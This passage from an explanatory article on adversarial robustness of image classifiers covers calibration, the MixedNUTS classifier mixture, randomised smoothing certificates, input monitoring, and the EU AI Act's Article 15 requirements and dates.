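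If a model is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, its calibration error on those predictions is 0.2. Budhkar and colleagues found that their detector's calibration error rose from 0.167 on clean images to 0.251 under attack. The detector was right on 97% of clean images, so it can't have been overconfident by 17 points on average. It was probably underconfident on them, which only wastes a reviewer's time, but under attack it became confidently wrong. A team should therefore report calibration separately for clean and perturbed inputs, and state whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on each.

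### A small radius or a combined penalty

A team can also choose a model trained at a radius between zero (ordinary training) and the full radius. With $r=1$, the break-even formula applied to the ImageNet results of Kang and colleagues favours adversarial training at 1/255 over ordinary training once attackers alter about 2% of inputs, and a radius of 4/255 becomes better at about 13%. Both thresholds would probably be higher against attackers who accept any wrong class.

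Adding tuned weight decay to adversarial training is the compromise that needs the fewest extra resources. In single runs by Rice and colleagues, a stronger L2 penalty with early stopping lowered $c$ without changing $g$ much.

### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

A team can also run two classifiers and combine their outputs. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this without any new training. The method depends on a difference in confidence. Robust models tend to be much more confident when right than when wrong, even under attack, while ordinary models under attack are often wrong with nearly 100% confidence.

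The mixture gives weight $\alpha$ to the robust model's probabilities and $1-\alpha$ to the ordinary model's. Bai and colleagues first replace the ordinary model's probabilities with 100% for its chosen class, so that an attack can't gain anything by making it more confident. Suppose the robust model prefers class A, with probability $p_A$, and the ordinary model prefers class B, to which the robust model gives $p_B$. The mixture chooses A if

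$$p_A-p_B \;>\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The combined system uses the robust model's prediction when that model's confidence is high, and the ordinary model's prediction when it is low. On clean images, the robust model tends to make its mistakes with low confidence, so the ordinary model can correct many of them.

To widen the difference in confidence, the method rescales the robust model's raw outputs, pushes the small ones towards zero and raises the result to a power. This almost never changes the class the robust model chooses, but it makes the model's low-confidence predictions even less confident. A search over 512 combinations sets the transformation's three constants along with $\alpha$. The search takes seconds on a laptop, but it first requires an attack on 1,000 images, which took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and just under three hours for ImageNet on one graphics processor.

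| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Computation per image (billion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 98.50% | 0% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 93.27% | 71.07% | 121 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed | 95.19% | 69.71% | 151 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 91.38% | 0% | 30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 75.22% | 42.67% | 78 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixed | 83.08% | 41.80% | 108 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 86.18% | 0% | 69 |
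| ImageNet | Robust | 78.92% | 59.56% | 68 |
| ImageNet | Mixed | 81.48% | 58.50% | 137 |

The mixture recovers between a third and a half of the lost clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy. It is the best of the three CIFAR-10 models when attackers alter between 4.5% and 59% of inputs, according to the break-even formula with $r=1$. With $r=10$, the range is 0.5% to 12%. Many teams that expect some attacks would see attack rates within these ranges.

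Because the 100% votes have no useful gradient, Bai and colleagues built a smooth approximation of the mixture to guide AutoAttack. When the approximation kept the full transformation of the robust model's outputs, accuracy on CIFAR-100 appeared to be 42.97%, but the gradient-free attack found 12 vulnerable images that the other attacks missed. When the approximation partly bypassed the transformation, measured accuracy fell to 41.80% and the gradient-free attack found no additional vulnerable images. The evaluation was careful, but a defence's designers have less incentive to break it than others do, so a team should have someone else attack the mixture before relying on it.

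A team would also need to test the mixture on natural corruptions. If fog leaves the robust model with low confidence in its correct answers, the mixture will rely on the ordinary model in those cases, which may raise or lower accuracy. The system also has to run both networks on every input, which doubles the computation on ImageNet and could make the system too slow for a vehicle or a robot.

### Certified bounds

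Where a single failure is very costly, a team may want proof that no small perturbation changes the answer. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen and co-authors gave the standard guarantee in 2019. It classifies many copies of an input, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability at least $p$ under the noise, and $p$ is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

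$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the certified radius is 0.58.

On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 certificate of 0.58 covers L-infinity perturbations only up to about 2.7/255, a third of the usual 8/255. Sampling also limits the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, so covering it takes noise with $\sigma$ of at least 0.46, nearly half the range from black to white, and 100,000 runs of the network for one image.

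More noise gives a larger certified radius but lowers ordinary accuracy, as *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) notes in its account of the method. The loss depends heavily on what the certificate covers. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) measures it for a classifier of images with text that started at 100% accuracy. Image noise of 0.5 lowered accuracy to 91.9%, and noise of 1.0 lowered it to 88.6%. Corrupting the text at a rate of 50% lowered accuracy to 3.8%, but only to 88.8% when the corruption was limited to words added at the end. A team can therefore sometimes certify a model against a narrow, realistic threat with an acceptable loss of accuracy, even if the loss from a general certificate would be too large.

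A team can get a proven bound from smoothing without adversarial training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier does poorly when smoothed because it is not robust to Gaussian noise, and that one remedy is to add such noise to the training images. This is ordinary augmentation, a form of standard regularisation. Adversarial training against the smoothed classifier improves the results further.

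The guarantee applies only to the data that received the noise. An audio classifier, for example, may convert a recording into a chart of frequencies before classifying it. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that if the noise is added to the chart, the guarantee covers changes to the chart and not to the recording, even if the resulting number looks better. The guarantee also doesn't prove that the label is right, since a smoothed classifier can be wrong throughout the certified radius.

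### Monitoring inputs in use

A monitor compares each new input with the training data, using either simple measures such as brightness, sharpness and noise, or the model's internal features. When an input looks unusual, the system can request a new scan, slow down or call a person.

Suppose 1% of inputs are perturbed, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 2% of clean inputs. It then flags 2.9% of all inputs, and about a third of the flags are correct. Whether this is practical depends on the consequences of a false alarm, which can range from the inconvenience of repeating an X-ray to the danger of braking hard on a motorway.

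Good monitoring reduces the need for adversarial training. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the perturbed inputs that would fool each model, and a person handles every flagged input correctly. Only a tenth of the errors on perturbed inputs then remain. In the CIFAR-10 example, this lowers $g$ from 75.3 to 7.5 and raises the break-even threshold from 7.3% to about 43%. These assumptions are reasonable for a dirty lens but not for a deliberate attack, because an attacker can search for perturbations that fool both the model and the monitor.

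Monitoring also shows whether the team's estimate of $q$ is still right. If the share of flagged inputs rises from 3% to 8% after a change of camera supplier, the team should repeat the calculation and probably the tests.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will soon require attention to both kinds of robustness in AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life cycle. The provider must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

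The article treats natural faults and attacks separately. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans. Systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. The article names adversarial examples among these attempts and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate".

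Testing only with AutoAttack would therefore give a team little evidence about environmental faults, and testing only with fog and blur would give it little about attacks. Article 15 doesn't set a maximum error or require a training method, so using adversarial training or weight decay doesn't automatically satisfy it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

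The requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

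A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the amendment, a system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and fulfils that law's conditions for high-risk AI.

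Vehicles and aircraft are in a separate part of Annex I, and Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. Instead, the rules for each sector will have to include corresponding requirements. For aviation, the European Parliament and Council require regulators to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing rules on AI safety components. The amendment moved machinery, which includes many robots, into the same part of the annex. The Commission must add requirements for machinery that apply by 2 August 2028.

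Technical standards should eventually explain what an appropriate level means in practice. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were due to finish them in August 2025 but missed the deadline. The delay was one reason for postponing the rules. Until the standards are ready, a provider has to choose its own limits for clean, robust and unseen error and be able to justify them to a regulator.
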